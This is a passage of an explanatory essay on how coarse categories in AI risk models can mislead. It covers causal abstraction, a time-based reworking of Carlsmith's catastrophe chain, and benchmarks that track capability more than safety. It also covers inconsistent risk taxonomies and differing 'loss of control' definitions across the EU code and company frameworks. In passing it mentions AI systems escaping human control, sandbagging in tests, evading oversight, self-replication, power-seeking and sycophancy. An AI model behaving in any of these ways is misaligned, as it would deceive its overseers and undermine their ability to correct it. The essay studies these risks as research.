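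The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when merging does no such damage. They called a chain *lumpable* with respect to a grouping if, for any two groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. With pᵢₖ for the probability of moving from state i to state k, the condition is

Σₖ pᵢₖ = Σₖ pⱼₖ for all states i and j in A,

where k runs over the states in B. The merged states then form a Markov chain of their own, whatever the starting mix. Mild and severe racing fail the test because their chances of moving to catastrophe are 1% and 9%. Two kinds of racing that differed in every other respect, such as which countries took part, could safely share a state if they led to each of the other groups with the same probabilities.

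Few real systems are likely to be exactly lumpable. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied *nearly decomposable* systems, meaning those whose variables interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. They showed that in the short run, each group settles into its own internal balance almost independently of the others. Over longer periods that balance roughly holds, so the whole can be described by an aggregate system with one variable for each group.

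If the world switched between mild and severe racing every few weeks and spent a quarter of its time in the severe state, the yearly risk would be about 3% whichever state it started in. The merged state would then be a good approximation, because the world would switch between mild and severe racing much faster than it would leave the merged state. If a switch took decades, the starting mix of mild and severe racing would affect the yearly risk for decades.

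The approximation always has some error if the groups interact at all, but the error will stay below any chosen limit above zero if the links between them are weak enough. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the error to the strongest coupling between the groups and to properties of the groups themselves.

Nobody has measured these couplings for the factors in AI risk models. A feedback loop that crosses several root factors is a reason to doubt that the couplings are weak, unless the influences between those factors are faint. The groups also need time to settle, and AI development may change the conditions before they do. The theory groups factors that interact strongly, which can produce quite different groups from sorting them by subject.

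### One aggregate, several interventions

A merged state can predict well and still mislead someone who tries to change it. In the example with fast switching, a treaty that made severe races rarer and one that only renamed or relocated the race would both count as policies on "racing", but only the first would lower the 3% figure.

The standard illustration comes from medicine. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider researchers who find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the example LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the medicine is simplified.)

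| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" in two ways. Raising HDL and keeping LDL low gives a 10% chance of heart disease, while raising LDL and keeping HDL low gives an 80% chance. Spirtes and Scheines also state that 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, which implies that 48% of the population has heart disease. The same instruction can therefore put a patient's risk much lower or much higher than average.

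Observing more people does not solve the problem. Among people whose cholesterol is naturally medium, the cause is more often high LDL, and about 61% have heart disease. That figure is the correct probability of heart disease for a randomly chosen person from this group, but it does not predict the effect of either treatment.

A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity either, because a trial of one drug would produce one definite number, with no sign that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines call such an answer misleading, and would accept either the whole range of possible effects or "can't tell". A researcher could also assign probabilities to the different ways of changing the total and average their effects, which gives a single number but makes the assumption behind it explicit.

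Some aggregates do have a single effect. In a second version of the example, both routes to medium cholesterol lead to a 30% chance of heart disease, so a doctor needs to know only the total. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low, so the effect of medium cholesterol on that disease still depends on the route. An aggregate can therefore be suitable for one outcome but not another, which matters for any AI risk model that uses the same root factors to predict several outcomes.

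The problem has a simple form when effects add up. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, describe an aggregate made of components with weights αⱼ, each of which changes the outcome by βⱼ per unit. Let dⱼ be the amount by which a policy moves component j when the aggregate rises by one. The effect of that rise is then

Σ βⱼdⱼ, where Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1.

Suppose a safety score is the plain average of four safeguards. One more point on the first safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, one more on the second or third lowers it by 0.1, and the fourth has no effect. A policy can raise the average by one point in several ways:

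| How the policy raises the average by one point | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| First safeguard up 4 | −1.6 percentage points |
| All four up 1 | −0.6 |
| Fourth safeguard up 4 | 0 |
| Fourth up 8, first down 4 | +1.6 |

In the last row, the safety score improves but the world becomes more dangerous. A given improvement in the score has the same effect under every policy only if each safeguard's effect is proportional to its weight. For a plain average, that means all four safeguards must be equally useful. Tsao and colleagues stress that any claim about the effect of an aggregate assumes a particular way of changing its components, even if nobody states it.

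Tsao and colleagues were writing about instrumental variables, a technique economists use to estimate causal effects when they cannot run experiments. A well-known application uses people's quarter of birth to estimate how an extra year of schooling affects their wages. But a year of schooling can consist of very different kinds of education, which probably affect wages differently. The technique correctly estimates a policy's effect if all these components have proportional effects, or if the policy changes them in the same proportions as the natural variation in the data did. Tsao and colleagues consider the second condition highly contrived.

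### What a coarse causal model must preserve

A *causal model* is a set of equations that determine each variable from others, with rules for what happens when someone intervenes and sets a variable from outside. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal test for whether a detailed model and a coarse one can both be causal descriptions of the same system. The two models' predictions about the effects of interventions must agree.

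There are two ways to predict what an intervention i will do to the coarse variables. An analyst can carry it out in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or translate the intervention into coarse terms and carry it out in the coarse model. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities:

τ(P_detailed under i) = P_coarse under ω(i), for every allowed intervention i.

Here τ is the rule that summarises detailed states, for example by adding LDL and HDL, and ω translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if it passes the test. They also require ω to preserve order, so if one detailed intervention only adds a step to another, its coarse version must not undo the other's.

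A model with only total cholesterol fails because a diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total. The coarse model must then predict the same effect on heart disease for both diets, while the detailed model predicts opposite effects. Rubenstein and colleagues believe this explains why some medical studies found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others found that it increased it.

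Averages can pass the test in special cases. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model can replace a set of causes and a set of effects with their averages if the relations are linear, every cause has the same total influence on the effects, and interventions set all the causes or all the effects at once. Suppose a one-point rise in one leaf factor adds 3, 1 and 0 points to three scenario classes, and a one-point rise in a second factor adds 0, 2 and 2. Each factor adds 4 points in total, so the average of the factors has a definite effect on the average of the classes. But only the first factor affects the first class, so if that class is AI takeover, the average of the factors has no definite effect on takeover. A model can therefore be sound for overall risk but misleading about a particular scenario.

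Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the test is too easy to pass, because models they regarded as significantly different can count as exact transformations of each other. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference. So can a convenient choice of ω, because the definition lets the modeller choose ω separately from τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which the coarse model passes even though it has lost a causal relationship.

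Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions. These require the two models to agree in every possible set of background circumstances, not just on average, and the summary rule determines how interventions translate. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful in practice. They warn against replacing three variables with their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes, as happened with cholesterol.

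One of their examples shows that whether a coarse model is adequate depends on which interventions it must represent. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group has the same probability of voting yes after seeing a given set of advertisements. A coarse model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still correctly predict the effect of the advertisements, but it cannot represent a canvasser changing a particular voter's mind. Similarly, an aggregate in an AI risk model could be adequate for predicting the effect of a treaty that affects all the aggregate's members in a known way, but useless for predicting the effect of a grant to a single laboratory.

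Few real aggregates will pass any exact test, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to coarse models that are only roughly right. Its running example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid, while the coarse model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. Earlier researchers had learned such a coarse model from data, and its predictions were useful but imperfect. The ideal gas law, a more familiar example, describes real gases only approximately but is still extremely useful.

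An approximate standard is the sensible choice for AI risk. The aggregate would be good enough for most decisions if every realistic way of lowering "racing" by ten points cut the risk by between 1 and 1.3 percentage points, but it would be a poor guide if the effect could be anywhere from a 3-point cut to a 1-point rise. Beckers and colleagues also note that some coarse interventions may have no clear meaning, such as changing a gas's temperature while its pressure and volume stay fixed. Reducing "racing" while every factor that makes it up stays the same would be just as unclear.

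The theory is still developing. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) distinguishes two main frameworks, one that maps variables and their values separately and one that maps only values. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) offers a formulation in which the choice of probabilities cannot hide a disagreement about interventions, so this part of Beckers and Halpern's criticism no longer applies.

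Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, any coarse model that meets their second strictest definition of faithfulness must sort the detailed variables into separate groups. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents coarse models that meet the definition without such groups. A model whose groups overlap therefore does not necessarily get interventions wrong, although the overlap makes it harder to say what changing one aggregate means.

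### Choosing interventions by aggregate scores

A funder with an impact table might pick the root factor with the highest score and fund whatever improves that factor most. This works if all the leaf factors grouped under it have similar effects per point. Otherwise, the funder can fund the wrong projects even if every score in the table is correct.

The error can be large in the lopsided world from the earlier example, where the exposures are 90, 10, 10 and 10 and harm rises with the cube of each score. Programme A lowers the worst exposure from 90 to 80. Programme B eliminates the three exposures of 10.

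| Programme | Fall in average exposure | Expected catastrophes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90 to 80 | 2.5 points | 0.0217 |
| B: three exposures from 10 to 0 | 7.5 points | 0.0003 |

Programme B looks three times as good by the average but is about 72 times less effective. The factor of 72 is specific to this example, but ranking by the average would give the wrong order for any curve where ten points at the top matter more than thirty at the bottom.

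Past data on aggregates can lead to the same mistake. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) attributes it to "incongruent comparisons". For example, suppose countries with a governance score of 61 have fewer AI incidents than countries with a score of 60. The higher-scoring countries may have stricter inspections but weaker research. The comparison would then mix a gain on one component with a loss on another, and would not show what would happen if a country gained a point without losing ground on any component.

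Scoring the intervention itself is safer. An analyst would estimate how much a proposed treaty or research programme changes each leaf factor, including any it makes worse, and trace those changes through to the outcome. This takes more work than looking up a root factor. A sensible compromise is to use the aggregate scores to decide which areas to examine more closely, but compare proposals only by their effects on leaf factors.

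### Adding time to Carlsmith's model

A compressed model can also lose the order of events. Carlsmith's chain has a deadline, 2070, but no dates for its six conditions, so it cannot represent researchers averting a catastrophe by solving the safety problem two years before it would have happened.

A modeller with a background in health economics rebuilt the chain to include time, for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The new version has three processes, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. The first is Carlsmith's chain leading to a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. The second leads to a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) that reduces this risk to zero. The third covers unrelated disasters, such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact or a permanent totalitarian regime. Each step has a probability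 and a duration.

The numbers came mainly from the modeller's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The simulation drew dates at random from the survey answers and ran thousands of times. The modeller kept the probability of each step at its survey average, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The estimated probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% without time in the model and 6.7% with it, almost a third lower.

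Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlsmith's own 5%, because the reanalysis assumes that advanced AI arrives before 2070, whereas Carlsmith put the probability of that at 65%. On the same assumption, Carlsmith's estimate would be about 8%.

The estimate fell because some of the simulated catastrophes now came after alignment had been solved. The median survey answers were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. But the answers varied widely, and about 20% of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe. A calculation that used only the medians would miss this and always place the solution a few years too late. For example, if catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, the medians are 2055 and 2060. Yet alignment comes first in three of the nine combinations, so a 9% risk would fall to 6%.

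The fall does not make humanity a third safer overall, because quite a lot of the probability moved to other disasters that happened before the AI catastrophe could. In the simulation, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, and the new structure made less difference when the time to catastrophe was shorter. Survey answers from 2022 may therefore overstate the effect for anyone who now expects events to move faster.

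The modeller acknowledged that some survey questions were ambiguous, that progress on alignment might depend more on money or expertise than on time, and that alignment might not be a single problem that researchers solve once. The last weakness seems the most serious, because if each new generation of AI systems needed its own solution, an early success would not remove the later risk, and the estimate would fall by less. The modeller did not claim that the new model was better than Carlsmith's in general, and considered Carlsmith's simpler chain adequate for a rough answer to whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

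One commenter who welcomed the reanalysis objected to its use of "s-risk" for a regime that permanently limits human flourishing, because people who study s-risks usually use the term for suffering on an enormous scale. The objection is to the label and does not change the 6.7% figure.

A separate criticism of Carlsmith's original structure pushes the estimate in the other direction. Participants in a discussion described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* argued that the chain is biased towards optimism, because humanity survives if any one of the six conditions fails. The opposite structure would list conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. With six conditions at 80% each, Carlsmith's structure gives a 26% chance of catastrophe and the opposite structure gives 74%. Because the opposite structure is biased towards pessimism, the participants wanted modellers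 to balance the two rather than switch.

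## When a category's name does not match its contents

People who use a risk model usually see the names of its categories but not the leaf factors inside them, so they assume that each category contains what its name suggests. When it doesn't, the category has a *label mismatch*. This can lead people to apply a score to the wrong thing, even if every score is correct and the aggregation rule suits the problem.

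A category's name can be broader than its contents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, has a category called "Political & Economic". Its 14 incidents link children to national security threats, such as radicalisation or a planned attack, so the category covers little economic harm. A name can also be narrower than its contents, as when a modeller files power cuts caused by faulty software under "cyberattacks". In *label drift*, the contents change while the name stays the same. A score can also mostly measure something other than what its name describes. For example, a test of mathematical talent with very wordy questions might mainly measure reading.

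In psychology, the *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two things differ because their names do. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives "privacy" as an example of a shared name. It can mean protection from an AI model leaking personal details from its training data or freedom from government surveillance, and a measure that secures one may do nothing for the other.

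A score has *construct validity* if it tracks the attribute it is meant to measure, which specialists in testing call its *construct*. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this idea to HarmBench, a standard set of test items (a benchmark) for checking whether AI models decline harmful requests. For the score to be valid, a general tendency to refuse must exist, and it alone must determine the answers. If a model refused questions about weapons for one reason and questions about fraud for another, a single refusal score would average two separate tendencies under one name.

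*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets out several separate checks for construct validity. The test items should cover the whole subject. Scores should correlate with scores for related attributes but not with scores for unrelated ones, and they should predict how a system behaves in use. A benchmark can give consistent results and still leave out much of what its name implies. *EvalSafetyGap* also summarises a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that many used contested or unclear definitions of what they measured. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

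### Changing members in the AI Transition Model

QURI's AI Transition Model has examples of label drift and of names that are too narrow or too broad. A QURI page updated on 3 January 2026 lists the key parameters of *Misalignment Potential* as alignment robustness, interpretability coverage and human oversight quality. A table of all 22 leaf factors on the Longterm Wiki instead lists technical AI safety, AI governance and lab safety practices under the same root factor. The page with the table mentions a November 2025 name change, so the two lists may well have been online at the same time.

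The lists differ in content as well as wording. Interpretability could reasonably count as part of technical safety, but regulation has no obvious place among the three January parameters. A new liability law could therefore improve the score under the list that includes regulation without changing the January score.

Suppose alignment robustness scores 40 out of 100, interpretability 20 and human oversight 60, where higher is safer. Their average is 40. If the next edition instead covers technical safety, which scores 40, and governance and lab practices, which both score 70, the average is 60. Someone comparing the two averages would conclude that the world had become much safer, although only the list of categories had changed.

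The name is also narrower than either list. It refers only to the goals of AI systems, but human oversight can catch a system with bad goals without improving those goals. The aggregate could therefore fall even if AI systems were as misaligned as before. Such a fall may be useful to know about, but "potential for harm from misaligned AI" would be a better name for the aggregate.

A category's name can also imply the wrong direction for its scale. The members on the January list are all desirable, but the root factor's name describes a danger. QURI's Longterm Wiki page on alignment robustness states that it "contributes to" misalignment potential, although more robust alignment makes misalignment less likely. The same page lists it as strongly reducing existential catastrophe, so a careful reader can tell which direction is intended. But anyone who averaged the members without reversing the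 scale would mistake safety improvements for increased risk.

The name "AI governance" is broader than the category's contents. In the Longterm Wiki, QURI defines the factor as external mechanisms that affect misalignment risk, such as regulations, oversight bodies and liability rules, and separates it from laboratories' internal practices. A law against using AI to design weapons would be AI governance in the ordinary sense, but it would not clearly belong in this category.

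The table also has a separate factor called "Governance", under the root factor Civilizational Competence. For how easily people could change each factor, QURI gives AI governance 55 out of 100 and governance 35. A language model may have guessed these numbers, but even with good numbers, a funder who asked how far governance can be improved would get two answers. A reform that strengthened both factors would also affect the model's totals through both, which can distort them.

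Longterm Wiki's *Civilizational Competence* is inconsistent about what the category contains. It lists four key parameters: governance, epistemics (how well a society forms accurate beliefs), societal resilience and adaptability. But its definition mentions only three components, and its list of related parameters has six. The difference between three and four may be harmless, since "societal adaptability" in the definition could cover both resilience and adaptability. It would matter to anyone who averaged the components, because governance would count for a third of the score under the definition and a quarter under the list of four.

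### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A category can mostly measure something other than what it is named for, even when its contents are fixed and well documented. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many popular AI safety benchmarks mainly reward general capability, and tested this in *Safetywashing*. If they were right, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

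They first needed a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. With zᵢⱼ for the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ for the weights, the capability score of model i is

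Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variance in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, setting the benchmark scales so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

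| Benchmark | What its name or purpose suggests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human supervision of very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral understanding | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Lack of discrimination | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
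| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in seeking power | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were as closely tied to capability as the capability benchmarks were to each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks often captured general capability.

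A benchmark's subject did not reliably predict how its scores correlated with capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, a kind of knowledge. They did worse on Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI, which test how a model tends to behave. Results also differed within BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite social stereotypes. The correlation with capability was −37.3% on questions whose text leaves the answer open and 76.8% on questions whose text supplies it.

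The clearest case is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and result. In its simplest form it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers given at that confidence that are correct. Only the (p − c)² part measures calibration. The rest shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

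Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. Another model answers 90% correctly but always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is only 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from miscalibration. Using the Brier score to rank models on calibration would therefore put the overconfident model first. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the correlation was 20.1% for a measure based only on the calibration part.

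Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. This takes little effort and would reveal cases like this one. But a high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark's name is wrong. A more capable model may really understand moral norms better, in which case ETHICS measures what it is supposed to measure but adds little to what a capability test already shows. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties will improve as models grow, and suggest that researchers then turn to problems that larger models will not solve.

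A strong negative correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark independent of it. Safety scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively. A developer can't raise the WMDP safety score by training a larger model, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing. Its label also matches its contents, because a measure of dangerous knowledge should track capability.

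A correlation of 82% leaves about a third of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained, and other influences could account for it. The sample is also small. The published correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, is 62.1%. If all 26 models had a result there, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

Another defence of these benchmarks is that researchers can use them properly by holding the model constant. The Brier score, for example, may well show which of two methods makes a given model better calibrated. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms rarely last. BBQ includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind still reported results on the clear ones as a safety metric.

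Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, the attempt to derive research problems from arguments about advanced AI, is a counterproductive guide to research. Their data don't support so broad a claim. The correlations show that existing benchmarks fail to isolate what the theory is about, which a defender of the theory could accept while asking for better benchmarks.

### What later studies found

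Later work largely supports the narrower finding. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites it among broader reasons to doubt that benchmarks measure what their creators claim. The fullest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias, and set aside eight benchmarks because of technical problems. It checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly.

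Benchmarks for the same concept often did not agree when the concept was refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Someone who switched from one bias benchmark to another could get a quite different ranking of models. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not refer to separable abilities.

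Desai and colleagues also found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models, so outsiders lack information about how biased those models are.

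Benchmarks with the same format also gave more similar rankings than benchmarks for the same concept. In a joint analysis, sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.28, compared with 0.14 for sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues classified benchmarks only by whether they used a language model as judge, sharing a concept no longer raised the correlation. An aggregate of tests with the same kind of judge may therefore partly measure how well models produce answers that judge scores highly.

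Some labels matched their contents well. Benchmarks of refusal and of over-refusal (excessive caution with harmless requests) gave strongly opposed rankings, as intended. The main patterns were also similar for models released before and after October 2024.

Tests of *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, show signs of the same fault. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) combined agents' safety results into a composite score and compared it with results on other tests. The composite correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and at −0.41 with safety from misaligned behaviour, so systems with higher composite scores tended to do worse on the misalignment measure. The audit covered only about 20 systems, and its uncertainty ranges are wide. The gap between the two correlations, which has a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.5, is much better supported than either correlation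 alone.

All of these checks assume that the parts of a well-named category should rise and fall together. That is reasonable if the parts are symptoms of one underlying trait, but some useful aggregates combine parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs. Weak correlation between those signs is no reason to rename the score. A root factor such as Civilizational Competence looks more like an Apgar score than a test of one trait, so it is better to check whether its members cover what its name describes and whether the total predicts the outcome.

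### Sorting 1,725 risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other people have described, and it is probably the largest attempt to put AI risks into one set of categories. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported over 700 entries at an early stage, and the March 2026 version has 1,725 from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues sort them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They could place 1,506 of the entries (87%), an average of about 215 per domain and 63 per subdomain.

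The team tried to code the collected risks with an existing classification and changed it until every relevant risk had a place. They left out entries that lacked detail or did not describe a risk. A second classification, by cause, records whether a human or an AI system brings about each risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. About a fifth of the risks had to go under "other" instead of "human" or "AI", because humans and AI systems cause them together or the source was unclear.

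Categories built this way probably fit the existing literature, but some of their names describe the contents poorly. The domain "Socioeconomic & environmental harm" includes competition between developers and governance failure. Both are mainly causes of harm, and a race that led developers to release an unsafe system could do damage that was neither economic nor environmental. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also covers plagiarism and creating humiliating sexual images.

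The domains also overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Help with developing weapons appears under both malicious use and dangerous capabilities. False information belongs to one domain if a system spreads it inadvertently and to another if someone uses the system for a disinformation campaign, so a coder who doesn't know the intention can't choose between them. Overlap is acceptable in a catalogue, where a user can look in both places, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who assigned each domain a probability and added them up.

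The contents have also changed, although openly. An edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) with just over 1,000 risks had 23 subdomains, and there are now 24. Anyone comparing the number of entries in each domain across editions therefore has to allow for the new subdomain as well as the additional documents.

Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code every risk independently, which they say would have reduced the chance of bias or error. They also haven't formally tested whether people outside the team would put new risks in the same categories. The closest thing to such a test is in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4o to sort an earlier set of the repository's risks into the seven domains. The results matched the MIT team's domains for 83% of the risks.

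Many of the disagreements involved risks that fit several domains. The MIT team had filed the ability of anonymous people to accumulate resources online under AI system safety, while GPT-4o put it under malicious use. Another entry mentioned false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o classified it as misinformation and the MIT team classified it as discrimination, and neither choice is clearly wrong. More training for coders would not settle such a case, because the problem is having to choose a single category.

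### How often people and language models agree

Studies of AI incidents give a better idea of how consistently coders sort real cases. Many use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share that chance would produce. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of incidents, and each puts 70% of them in one category and 30% in another. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so kappa is only 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

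Labellers can agree closely when the categories are few and narrow. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four types of cause, using a rulebook that two of them had tested and revised on a pilot sample. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89, but only 31 failures were labelled twice, so the true value could be as low as 0.75.

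For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently sorted 150 of the incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on what had gone wrong with the AI system. News reports usually describe who suffered and how, but coders often have to guess the technical cause. This is a problem for risk models because many of their leaf factors are causes.

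Language models have had mixed results. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers identified the work tasks involved in 100 incidents and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. A language model's agreement with their joint answers was 0.76, and it rose to 0.97 after they improved the instructions. They measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so the model would probably do worse on new ones.

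*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a study of AI security incidents, let coders attach several tags to each case. It measured agreement between two coders as the number of tags they shared divided by the number either had used. Agreement averaged 0.71 among three people on five incidents, but was only about 0.55 between language models and the human coders. The study concluded that language models should support human coders, not replace them. The sample is tiny, but allowing several tags suits overlapping risks better than making coders choose one.

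*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks an expert ranking of security weaknesses against recorded incidents. Three language models each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope". The study separates the incidents on which all three agreed from the rest, and shows which pairs of categories the models confused most. This is more useful than a single overall agreement rate because it shows which definitions need work. However, agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it may seem, since they learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes.

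A low error rate can still badly distort the count for a rare category, and rare categories are often the most important ones in work on catastrophic risk. If coders wrongly put 1% of the other 1,317 incidents involving children under "Political & Economic", that category would grow from 14 incidents to about 27. A risk model that took its frequencies from such data would nearly double the apparent rate of youth radicalisation through AI.

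High agreement between coders doesn't show that a category's name is accurate. Coders with a clear rulebook could agree every time that a failure of governance belongs under "Socioeconomic & environmental harm", and someone who read only the heading would still misunderstand what the category's total includes.

### "Loss of control" in the EU code and company frameworks

Regulators and developers use similar names for categories with different boundaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, self-replication and evasion of human oversight among the possible sources.

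The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no category with that name. It covered some of the same risks under "AI self-improvement", one of three categories with formal thresholds. Autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (a model hiding its abilities in tests) were research categories, which had no such thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 discussed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down, but under the heading of misalignment.

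Harmful manipulation is another of the four risks in the EU code, which describes it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Google DeepMind added a category with the same name in September 2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April and planned to address it through other policies, such as its rules for users.

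OpenAI's framework covered loss of control but largely left out manipulation, although someone who compared only the headings would conclude that it covered neither. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has assessed a risk therefore has to match the definitions item by item, and should also check whether a matching item has a threshold.

### The case for keeping imperfect labels

Category names often fail to match their contents, but revising a category whenever someone finds a fault makes it harder to compare one year with another. An imperfect category can still show whether something is rising or falling if its contents stay the same. When modellers keep revising the contents, an apparent trend may reflect only those revisions.

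Some research would be very difficult without fixed categories. Rao and colleagues used the MIT domains to compare the risks that developers mentioned up to 2022 with those they mentioned up to 2024. They also compared developers' concerns with those of researchers and with recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers gave them little attention. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) similarly describes how researchers used shared categories to sort more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover.

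Such comparisons can be reliable despite a fair amount of misclassification if the errors are the same everywhere. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, the errors differed somewhat because the MIT team labelled the researchers' risks while GPT-4o classified the incidents. In the validation test, GPT-4o put 32 risks under malicious use that the MIT team had put in other categories. Those were only about 3% of the 967 risks then in the repository, so an error of this size could exaggerate a large gap between researchers and incidents but could not create one.

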